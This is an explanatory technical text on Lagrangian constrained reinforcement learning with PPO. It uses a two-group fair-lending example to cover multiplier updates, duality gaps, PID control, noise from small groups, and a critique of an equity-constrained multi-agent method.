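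$$10-10a-\lambda=0,\qquad 4-10b+\lambda=0$$

so $a=1-\lambda/10$ and $b=0.4+\lambda/10$. The gap is $0.6-\lambda/5$, which equals 0.1 when $\lambda=2.5$. The lender then accepts 75% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 65% in group 2. Its return is 5.175, a loss of 0.625 or 10.8%.

Four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, identify this solution:

$$\nabla J=\lambda\,\nabla C,\qquad C\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,(C-\varepsilon)=0$$

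The last condition means that either the policy uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero. In the example, the first condition means that the return rises by 2.5 per unit of $a$ and falls by 2.5 per unit of $b$, so changing both rates by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged and does not increase the return. The conditions guarantee the best solution here because the return is a concave function of the two rates. For a neural network, they can also hold at a policy that is better only than its close neighbours.

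The multiplier also measures how much return the lender would gain from a slightly larger budget. For any budget between 0 and 0.6, the same algebra gives $\lambda=5(0.6-\varepsilon)$ and a best return of

$$R(\varepsilon)=5.8-2.5\,(0.6-\varepsilon)^2,\qquad \frac{dR}{d\varepsilon}=5\,(0.6-\varepsilon)=\lambda$$

Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the return from 5.175 to 5.19975, a gain of almost 2.5 times 0.01.

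| Budget ε | λ | a | b | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 5.800 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.700 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.400 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 5.175 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 4.900 |

Narrowing the gap from 60 points to 40 lowers the lender's return by 0.1, while narrowing it from 20 to 0 lowers it by 0.5. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measure how restrictive a limit is by this slope, the extra return per unit of allowed cost. The slope also depends on the units of the reward. If return were measured in units a tenth of the size, every return and every λ in the table would be ten times larger, but the acceptance rates would be the same.

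### Training the policy at a given price

A real lender has no formula for its return, and a neural network produces its acceptance rates. PPO needs an advantage for each recorded decision, and that advantage now has to reflect both profit and unfairness.

If the numbers of qualified applicants in the two groups, $N_1$ and $N_2$, are fixed, the gap is a sum of costs, with $1/N_1$ for each qualified applicant accepted from group 1 and $-1/N_2$ for each one accepted from group 2. A cost critic predicts the sum of the remaining costs, and its predictions give a cost advantage $\hat A^{c}_t$, just as the reward critic's predictions give $\hat A_t$. Lear and Zhang estimate their gap more directly, by splitting each small batch of recorded decisions by group and comparing the two parts. They then add the resulting constraint to PPO's objective.

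The standard method combines the two advantages into one:

$$\hat A^{\lambda}_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\lambda\,\hat A^{c}_t}{1+\lambda}$$

When λ = 2.5, a loan to group 1 with a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.2 has a numerator of 0.4 − 2.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so PPO makes this profitable loan less likely. A loan to group 2 with a reward advantage of −0.3 and a cost advantage of −0.2 has a numerator of −0.3 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so PPO makes it more likely even though it loses money.

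A single critic trained on $r_t-\lambda c_t$ would also work, and earlier methods used one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate critics for $r_t$ and $c_t$ because λ may change quickly. Each change makes a combined critic's predictions out of date, whereas separate critics need no retraining when only λ changes.

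They also explain that without the division by 1 + λ, a large multiplier can change the network's weights so much that learning becomes unstable. The division leaves the best policy unchanged, since it multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant, and it makes the reward and cost weights sum to one. At λ = 2.5, reward has a weight of 29% and cost 71%. OmniSafe, an open-source library of constrained methods, uses the same formula, as does the code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for SafePO, a similar library.

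PPO then takes its usual clipped steps with $\hat A^{\lambda}_t$ in place of $\hat A_t$. Implementations differ in what they clip. The OmniSafe library combines the advantages and clips the result, while Stooke and colleagues clip a reward term and a cost term separately. The FSRL library clips only the reward term. Making a cost-reducing action more likely therefore keeps improving the objective even after the action's probability ratio has left the clipping range, so a large multiplier can move the policy further in one update than PPO normally allows.

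FSRL can also rescale the reward and cost advantages to each have a standard deviation of 1 within the batch before combining them. If their original standard deviations are $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$, the effective multiplier on the original scale is $\lambda\sigma_r/\sigma_c$, so λ alone does not directly show how much return the lender would gain from a larger budget.

### Updating the multiplier

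The slope of the Lagrangian in λ is $-(C-\varepsilon)$. The policy maximises the Lagrangian and the multiplier minimises it, so λ should move against this slope, upwards when the cost exceeds the budget and downwards when there is slack. With step size η and a floor at zero, the dual update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\hat C$ is the average cost measured in the latest batch. Without the floor, λ could turn negative and reward the policy for unfairness.

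For an absolute gap, the full algorithm needs two multipliers but only one cost critic, because the two one-sided costs differ only in sign.

```
start with a policy, a reward critic and a gap critic
set λ₊ = 0 and λ₋ = 0

repeat:
    run the policy and record a batch of decisions
    D = measured gap, group 1 minus group 2
    A = reward advantages, from the reward critic
    G = gap advantages, from the gap critic

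    M = (A − (λ₊ − λ₋)·G) / (1 + λ₊ + λ₋)
    take several clipped PPO steps, using M as the advantage
    fit the reward critic and the gap critic to the batch

    λ₊ = max(0, λ₊ + η·( D − ε))
    λ₋ = max(0, λ₋ + η·(−D − ε))
```

OmniSafe updates the multiplier before the policy, so each policy step uses a multiplier based on the current batch rather than the previous one. Updating the policy first would give the same fixed points.

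Common implementations depart from the formulas in two ways. First, the dual update often uses an episode's undiscounted cost, as in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, while the advantages are discounted. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of about 2.5 when γ = 0.99. Costs that arrive long after a decision therefore count for less in the policy step than in the multiplier update. Second, SafePO passes the violation through Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With SafePO's default step size of 0.035, the first update raises λ by about 0.035 whether the cost is 1 or 25 over the limit.

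### How the step size shapes the path

In the two-rate example, suppose the lender finds the best policy for each new λ before the next dual update. The gap is then $0.6-\lambda/5$, so each update multiplies λ's distance from 2.5 by $1-\eta/5$, as long as λ stays above the floor.

| Update | η = 1 | η = 8 | η = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0 |
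| 3 | 1.22 | 3.04 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 6 |

With a step size of 1, the multiplier approaches 2.5 smoothly from below. With 8, it overshoots to 4, falls to 1.6, rises to 3.04, and settles after smaller and smaller swings. With 12, it never settles and alternates between 0 and 6. At λ = 0 the lender accepts 100% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and at λ = 6 it accepts 40% and 100%. Both groups have an average acceptance rate of 70% over the cycle, but each policy has a gap of 60 points. The average return is 4.0, compared with the 5.175 that the lender could earn while meeting the limit.

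This trace uses only the limit on group 1's lead. At λ = 6, group 2 leads by 60 points, which the full constraint also forbids, so $\lambda_-$ should rise too. With both multipliers, even a step size of 8 fails from the same start. The first overshoot puts group 2 ahead by 20 points and raises $\lambda_-$ to 0.8, which strengthens the swing back towards group 1. The swings then grow until the lender alternates between two pairs of rates, 100% and 0%, then 20% and 100%. With step sizes up to 7, $\lambda_-$ stays at zero and the other multiplier reaches 2.5.

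PPO doesn't find the best policy between updates of λ either. Suppose each policy update covers only a tenth of the distance to the best rates for the current λ. With a step size of 1, which was smooth before, λ climbs to about 4.1 over 14 updates before it starts to fall. This happens because λ keeps rising as long as the gap exceeds the budget, even while the gap is shrinking.

Stooke and colleagues describe this as integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. They saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most of their simulated robot tasks, and reduced them by making λ also respond to the size and trend of the current violation. Convergence proofs instead assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before λ is large enough. In a simulator this only takes extra time, but a lender that trained on real applicants would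 treat people unfairly during training. Yu and colleagues mention such violations as a drawback of Lagrangian methods.

### From constrained MDPs to PPO-Lagrangian

The theory is much older than PPO. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian approach and a related linear program for constrained MDPs with total costs, including discounted ones. Spoor and colleagues credit Borkar (2005) with bringing the multiplier into actor–critic learning, which trains a policy and a critic together. In Borkar's scheme, the policy and critic learn faster than the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues later used a similar update with deep networks.

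*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI, made Lagrangian PPO a standard baseline. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They argued that a designer cannot tell before training which fixed penalty will produce the required level of safety, but can set that level directly with a constraint.

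Ray and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on 18 tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scored 1 on both return and excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 on return and 0.026 on excess cost. Constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method designed to stay close to the limit at every update, scored 0.784 on return and 0.593 on excess cost. This surprised them because earlier work had found the opposite ranking.

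The constraint accounts for only part of the 76% loss of return. On the same tasks, the same multiplier combined with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, gave a higher return (0.331) and a lower excess cost (0.018). With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return rounded to 0.00, and Ray and colleagues wrote that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe walking at all. They had tuned each method by hand and warned that the scores did not show the best that each could do.

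### When the price loses nothing

Replacing a limit by a price can fail in principle, even with perfect training. For any λ, let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because a policy that meets the limit pays no charge. The lowest value of $d(\lambda)$ over all prices is thus an upper bound on the best permitted return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. In the two-rate example

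$$d(\lambda)=5.8-0.5\lambda+0.1\lambda^2$$

whose minimum, at λ = 2.5, is 5.175. This is exactly the best permitted return, so the duality gap is zero.

Suppose instead that a lender can choose among only three policies, with a budget of 0.2 for the gap between groups.

| Policy | Return | Gap | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.4 | 10 − 0.2λ |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 4 + 0.2λ |
| Z | 6 | 0.2 | 6 |

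Z is the best policy within the budget, but a search over λ will never find it because no value of λ gives it the highest score. X scores more than 7 when λ is below 15, Y scores more than 7 when λ is above 15, and both score exactly 7 at 15. The duality gap is 1.

Randomisation removes the problem. A lender that follows X or Y with equal probability has an expected return of 7 and an expected gap of 0.2, which is better than Z and within the budget. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this works whenever rewards and costs are bounded, policies may randomise freely, and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

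The proof uses the occupation measure of a policy, the share of discounted time that it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure. The average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, and for every point on the curve, some Lagrange multiplier makes that point optimal. The third policy can randomise at each decision instead of picking one of the two policies at random at the start of each run. Altman had shown that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap between the corresponding linear programs.

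*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that the result holds even though return and cost are not concave functions of the policy. However, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that the optimal policy of a constrained MDP may have to choose its actions at random. In lending, two applicants with the same score and group can therefore get different decisions.

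A zero duality gap also does not guarantee that training ends with a policy that meets the limit. At λ = 15, X, Y and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian. If the lender always picks X or Y rather than a mixture, and the dual updates start from λ = 14 with a step size of 10, λ alternates between 14 and 16 and the lender alternates between X and Y. The average fairness gap over the updates meets the limit, but half of the policies have twice the permitted gap.

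Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. If a network can come within ν of any policy, measured by the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state, Paternain and colleagues show that the optimal value of the price-based problem falls below the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\nu B\big)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda_\nu$ is the multiplier of a slightly tighter problem. With $B_0 = B = 1$, $\lambda_\nu = 2.5$, $\nu = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall is at most 0.35, out of a largest possible return of 100. Many networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution. This limitation matters for robots with continuous controls, but not for a lender that only accepts or refuses, because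 one probability per applicant covers every possible random choice between two actions.

Their convergence theorem makes the harder assumption, that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for each Lagrange multiplier. Nothing guarantees this for PPO. They tested the theory on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact algorithm found the best route for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring squares alike, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned to reach the goal.

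### Why a ratio can break the guarantee

The proof requires the cost of a mixture of policies to be the weighted average of the costs of those policies, but true positive rates don't average this way. Suppose a lender can use policy P, policy Q or any mixture of them, and the extra lending under Q makes many more people in group 1 creditworthy.

| | Return | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Gap |
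|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50 of 100 qualified | 50 of 100 qualified | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 360 of 400 qualified | 50 of 100 qualified | 40 points |

In an equal mixture, group 1 has on average 205 acceptances among 250 qualified applicants, a rate of 82%. The gap is 32 points, not 20, because Q contributes four times as many qualified applicants to group 1's rate as P does.

With a budget of 20 points, the lender can use Q at most 20% of the time. At that limit, group 1's rate is 112/160, or 70%, and the return is 2. Maximizing the Lagrangian never produces this mixture. At any positive multiplier, a mixture of P and Q scores less than the better of the two, and at the best multiplier, λ = 25, P and Q each score 5. The duality gap is therefore 3, and Lagrangian training would swing between a policy with no fairness gap and one with twice the permitted fairness gap. A lender with more policies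 to choose from might have a smaller duality gap, or none, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Fixing a target rate in advance, as in the band constraints of the previous section, restores the guarantee because it makes every cost additive, but it raises the number of multipliers from two to four. Slater's condition also holds if the band has some width. With a band from 70% to 80%, for example, a lender that accepts every applicant with probability 0.75 is strictly inside the band for both groups. If the band has no width, no policy can be strictly inside it, so the condition fails.

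With limits at every step, a direct Lagrangian treatment would need even more multipliers, two per step. Valdrighi and colleagues use such limits but replace the multipliers with a fixed weight on the excess gap in the advantage.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap, even with additive costs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) evaluates policies by their worst case over a range of transition probabilities, as when a lender is unsure how much a default lowers a credit score. In the paper's worked example, the gap is positive but falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

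## Setting the budget, step size and cap of the multiplier

Users of Lagrangian PPO don't have to guess a penalty, but they still have to choose the budget, the multiplier's starting value, step size, update frequency and cap, and the units of reward and cost. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from simulated robots, where the cost measures unsafe contacts or excessive speed. A gap between two groups' true positive rates is a smaller number and much harder to measure, so some of the advice is different for fairness constraints.

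### The budget

The budget ε is the only setting with a meaning outside the program. A regulator can decide that true positive rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points without knowing anything about PPO, but nobody knows beforehand how much the limit will reduce return. Spoor and colleagues measured this trade-off on eight robot tasks. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed value with two automatic update rules at two cost limits per task. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

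Tightening the limit rarely lowered the return at a constant rate. For a hopping robot, the return depended strongly on the limit when the limit was below about 25, weakly between 25 and 300, and strongly again above 300. The best update rule also differed between tasks, and between the two limits on the same task. Results at a single limit can therefore mislead, so a lender with the resources should train at several.

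Meeting the limit on average also leaves many runs above it. With the hopping robot and a limit of 25, one automatic rule ended with an average cost of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2, so nearly half of its runs may have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A lender that must stay below 5 points could train with ε = 0.03. In the two-rate example, this margin would reduce the return by about 1%.

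### Putting reward and cost on one scale

Because the correct λ depends on the units of reward and cost, a change of units means that the starting value and step size have to change too. Stooke and colleagues proposed multiplying the cost gradient by

$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta C\rVert}$$

so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the network's weights when λ = 1. They tested this on a simple robot with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the correction, training went very differently at the three scales. With it, the learning curves were nearly identical, and λ = 1 became a natural starting value.

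The correction doesn't remove the need to search for λ. Spoor and colleagues used it in every run, and the fixed λ values they selected for the different limits still ranged from 0.07 to 7.95.

| Task | λ for a limit of 25 | λ for the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
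| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

With the correction, the penalty per unit of unfairness, measured in units of return, is λβ rather than λ, and it changes as the gradients change during training.

Default settings from robotics may not suit fairness work. The example in SafePO's documentation has a cost limit of 25, whereas a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. The example starts λ at 0.001 and uses a step size of 0.035. If λ changes by the step size times the violation, a gap 10 percentage points over the budget adds only 0.0035 per update, and λ takes more than 700 updates to reach 2.5. With SafePO's Adam optimiser, the size of a steady violation does not affect how fast λ grows, so λ reaches 2.5 in about 70 updates.

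### Starting value, step size and update interval

The developers of OmniSafe warn that a large starting value or step size for λ can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. Experiments by Spoor and colleagues suggest that starting λ at its final value, if one knew it, is not the best choice. With a four-legged robot and a limit of 25, a fixed λ of 1.28 gave an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both rules that updated λ automatically averaged more than 3,300. In an earlier version of the study with four navigation tasks, ordinary dual updates matched the best fixed λ on two tasks and beat it on the other two.

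Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the different paths training takes. In the navigation experiments, λ started at 0.001 so that the robot could learn its task before the penalty became large.

Convergence proofs assume that the multiplier is updated more slowly than the policy, but Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, found the reverse in the default settings of three widely used codebases. The policy's step size is 0.0003 and the multiplier's is 0.035 or 0.05, about 117 or 167 times as large, so the proofs do not cover these settings. Practitioners have a reason to use a fast multiplier, since a slow one leaves the constraint violated for a long time.

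λ and the cost can oscillate. λ peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, so the cost then falls well below it. λ then declines too far, the cost exceeds the limit again, and the cycle repeats with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

Stooke and colleagues varied the step size over a wide range with a four-legged robot. Larger steps made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared. This seems to contradict the two-rate lender example, where large steps caused the swings, but that lender found its best policy between updates of λ. PPO changes the policy only a little per update, so a fast multiplier jumps between its extremes before the policy has changed much. This holds the cost near the limit, while the policy learns mostly about reward in some updates and mostly about cost in others. In a related task, a step size of 0.1 removed the oscillations but lowered the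 final return.

Baelde describes another source of oscillation in environments that change periodically, as the demand for loans might over a year. The policy learns from a cost critic that lags behind the changes, while λ is updated from the current measured cost. If the two imply different effects of the policy on the cost, and the difference varies periodically, the oscillations can grow. The largest tolerable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio between the step sizes, so it is a tenth as large at a ratio of 100 as at a ratio of 1. Using the same estimate for both updates removes this cause but shifts the enforced limit by the estimate's bias. The proofs concern a linear approximation near the solution, but Baelde also observed the effect in a trained agent.

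Most programs update λ once per batch. In the runs of Spoor and colleagues, a batch held 20,000 steps and PPO made up to 40 passes over it. Waiting for several batches gives the policy more time to respond to each update. When the gap changes slowly, waiting for $K$ batches has about the same effect as dividing the step size by $K$, so the interval and the step size have to be tuned together. If the update pools the data from all $K$ batches, a longer interval also makes the measured gap less noisy.

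### Proportional and derivative control

To reduce oscillation, Stooke and colleagues borrowed the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use to hold a temperature or speed at a set level. With $\Delta_k=\hat C_k-\varepsilon$ as the violation at update $k$, and $(\cdot)_+$ meaning that negative values become zero, the rule is

$$I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+,\qquad \lambda_k=\big(K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,(\hat C_k-\hat C_{k-1})_+\big)_+$$

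The integral $I_k$ accumulates past violations. Used alone, it gives the ordinary dual update with step size $K_I$. The proportional term depends on the current violation and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit, and is zero when the cost is decreasing.

In the two-rate example with a slow policy, the ordinary rule raises λ to 4.1, and the gap falls past its 10-point limit and reverses, leaving group 2 ahead by about 5 points. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=5$ raises λ to 3 at the first update. λ then peaks at about 3.4, and the gap falls no lower than 7 points. The sum of the violations over the first descent drops from 4.1 to 2.9.

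Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in four robot tasks. Proportional control reduced violations during training for all but the largest values of $K_I$. It also kept returns high over a wide range of $K_I$, so the exact step size mattered less. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot in the task they show.

Later tests are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates after considerable tuning. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared the two on nine tasks with five seeds each. PID had a higher average return on all five locomotion tasks, though only barely on some, and a far lower average return on all four navigation tasks. For instance, a simple robot moving to goals scored 6.4 with PID and 21.8 with ordinary updates, and a car scored 6.2 and 27.7. Spoor and colleagues also found no consistent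 winner, but they tested only one PID setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and no derivative term.

The three coefficients probably explain the disagreement. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of them, together with a method for reducing conflicts between constraints, and still found the behaviour of λ sensitive to the choice. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) explains this theoretically by showing that proportional-integral control is equivalent to the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. A larger coefficient damps oscillation, but a very large one makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the objective is far steeper in some directions than in others and gradient steps work badly. The best value depends on the solution, which is unknown before training.

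Belouadah and colleagues propose adding a correction to λ during violations, equal to a constant times the violation divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. The correction is larger where changing the policy has little effect on the cost and smaller where a small change could overshoot. In their own tests, the method had a higher return than both ordinary and PID updates on seven of the nine tasks, and its average costs were within the limit on all nine. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) draws more on control theory, using a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its update includes the ordinary and PID rules as special cases.

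### Build-up and the cap

During a long violation, λ can grow far beyond the value it needs, and the policy can't recover its return until λ falls. A tight fairness budget slows that fall, because an absolute gap can exceed the budget by almost 1 but can be at most ε below it. With ε = 0, λ never falls. With ε = 0.05, one update at a gap of 0.55 raises λ by 0.5η, and undoing that takes ten updates at a gap of zero.

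A cap limits the build-up of λ, but if the cap is below the value that the constraint requires, training will never meet the budget. The two-rate lender needs λ = 2.5 for a gap of 10 points. With a cap of 2, the gap stays at 20 points however long the lender trains.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to set the cap for agents that adjust λ after training. The cap is the largest multiplier reached before the return falls to 75% of its value at λ = 0. This gave a cap of 1 in one task, 10 in two tasks and 30 in two more. The step size equaled the cap, with violations scaled by the largest budget in use. On average, λ peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the caps left ample room. However, if meeting a fairness constraint reduced a lender's return by more than a quarter, this rule would set the cap too low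 to meet the constraint.

Raising the cap above a certain level often has no effect. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) trained a language model to be helpful while limiting harmful answers, with caps of 5, 10 and 20. All three caps gave the same scores to four decimal places, presumably because λ never reached 5. In programs that divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, the weight on cost also levels off as λ grows. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increases that weight from 50% to 67%, but raising it from 12 to 15 only increases it from 92% to 94%.

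### Noise from a small group

Suppose a batch contains 200 qualified applicants from group 1 and 20 from group 2, and the policy accepts each of them with probability 0.5. The policy is perfectly fair, but the measured rates will differ by chance. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\Big(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\Big)}=\sqrt{0.25\,(0.005+0.05)}\approx 0.12$$

and the average absolute gap is this number times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.09. With a budget of 0.05, the fair policy appears to break the limit in about two batches out of three. Each update raises λ by 0.044η on average. After 100 updates with η = 1, λ is around 4.4, more than the two-rate lender needed to close a gap of 60 points completely.

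The rising λ can also damage the policy. If PPO trains on the measured absolute gap, it can lower the penalty by accepting nearly all qualified applicants or nearly none, because the rates vary less at those extremes. At an acceptance rate of 95%, the average absolute gap is about 0.04, which is within the budget. The constraint would then push the lender towards one of these extremes without making it fairer.

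Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Bringing the average absolute gap down to 0.05 takes 3.5 times as many applicants, and bringing it down to 0.025 takes 14 times as many. Adding people from group 1 barely helps, since group 2 causes 91% of the variance. With 200 qualified people from each group, the average absolute gap would be 0.04.

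A moving average works only if the program averages the signed gaps first and then takes the absolute value. Averaging the absolute gaps of 100 batches gives a precise but wrong estimate of 0.09. Averaging the signed gaps of ten batches lets gaps favouring group 1 cancel those favouring group 2, which reduces the absolute value to about 0.03 on average. However, the moving average responds late to real changes, which encourages oscillation, and it hides a policy that favours group 1 in one batch and group 2 in the next.

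The best basic remedy is to keep the sign of $\hat D$ and use one multiplier for each direction. For a fair policy, the two violations, $\hat D-\varepsilon$ and $-\hat D-\varepsilon$, both average −0.05, so both multipliers drift towards zero. Noise in $\hat D$ still occasionally raises them above zero. If the policy does not react, a standard bound for random walks with a floor implies that each multiplier averages at most about 0.14η, so a small step size makes the remaining disturbance negligible.

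Yin and colleagues limit squared gaps, which are biased upward as absolute gaps are, but the bias is easy to remove. If decisions are independent, subtracting $\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)/(n_g-1)$ for each group from the measured squared gap gives an estimate that is correct on average, where $\hat p_g$ is the group's measured rate.

PID control is hard to use with so much noise. With $K_P=5$, the proportional term moves λ by about 0.6 in a typical batch, even though the policy is fair. The derivative term responds only to increases, so random ups and downs do not cancel. On average, it adds about $0.07K_D$ to λ before the floor at zero applies. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms to cope with noisy cost estimates, and such smoothing is essential for a group of 20.

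### The Equity-Lagrangian Dual method

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, deal with small differences by ignoring them. Their Equity-Lagrangian Dual method is for teams of programs, called agents, that share a resource, and it aims to give every agent nearly the same outcome. If agent $i$ receives $x_i$ and the average is $\bar x$, anything between $(1-\tau)\bar x$ and $(1+\tau)\bar x$ counts as equal. The excess of an agent outside this tolerance band is

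$$e_i=\big(|x_i-\bar x|-\tau\bar x\big)_+$$

The inequity score, called the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, is the amount of excess that would have to move between agents for all of them to have the same excess:

$$H=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|e_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}e_j\Big|$$

The constraint applies to $\bar H=H/N$.

Suppose four agents complete 20, 10, 10 and 0 jobs, and τ = 0.2. The band runs from 8 to 12, the excesses are 8, 0, 0 and 8, and $H$ is 8. If the agents instead complete 20, 20, 0 and 0 jobs, the division is less equal, but every agent has an excess of 8, so $H$ is 0. This contradicts the paper's proposition that a more unequal division of the same total never gets a lower score.

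The problem is worst with two groups. Both are always equally far from their average, so $H$ is zero however unequal they are, and λ would never rise. The method in its present form cannot enforce equal opportunity between two groups. Nguyen and colleagues mention a signed version of the score that would avoid this by treating deviations above and below the average differently.

The method applies the usual dual update every $K$ episodes, with $\bar H-\varepsilon$ as the violation. The long interval is meant to keep λ slower than the policy and so reduce oscillation. Between these updates, each agent learns from a combined advantage:

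$$A_{t,i}=\big(G^{\text{eff}}_{t,i}-b^{\text{eff}}_t\big)-\lambda\big(\gamma^{T-1-t}s_i-b^{\text{eq}}_t\big)-\lambda\alpha\,(s_i-\bar s_t)$$

$G^{\text{eff}}_{t,i}$ is the agent's discounted future reward in an episode of $T$ steps, and the two $b$ terms are baselines, averages that reduce noise. The signal $s_i$ is the agent's excess divided by the number of agents outside the band, or 0 if the agent is inside the band, and $\bar s_t$ is the average of this signal. For methods that train all the agents together, a team-wide cost based on $\bar H$ can replace $s_i$ in the middle term.

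The last term is optional, with α between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as reducing noise without biasing the gradient, but $s_i$ depends on the agent's actions, so the term also increases the penalty.

The method was added to four existing algorithms for training teams of agents: COMA, WQMIX, FEN and SOTO. FEN and SOTO already include a fairness objective. The results are averages over 100 independent runs, with the tolerance and budget tuned on separate validation data. In one test, ten agents chase three moving resources and become larger and faster with each capture, which makes further captures easier. The method lowered the inequity score in this test and improved the worst-off agent's outcome, while total reward stayed similar or improved.

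In the job-scheduling test, four agents share one server. Utilisation is the fraction of time the server is busy. The table gives results without and then with the new method. The ranges for SOTO cover its two standard versions.

| Base method | Utilisation | Worst-off agent | Best-off agent | Inequity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.61 | 17.58 → 10.46 |
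| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.11 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 9.08 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 10.90 → 7.43 |
| SOTO | 0.98–0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.93–0.98 → 0.85 | 21.19–22.87 → 17.90 |

COMA's inequity score fell by 40% with a three-point loss of utilisation, and FEN's fell by 32% with no loss. These scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 across runs, but with 100 runs the differences in the averages are clear. WQMIX became far less equal and used the server more than twice as much, which is an exception to the 20% to 60% reductions in inequity that Nguyen and colleagues report in their conclusion. A penalty on inequity gives the agents no direct reason to use the server more, so the extra utilisation probably came from a side effect on training.

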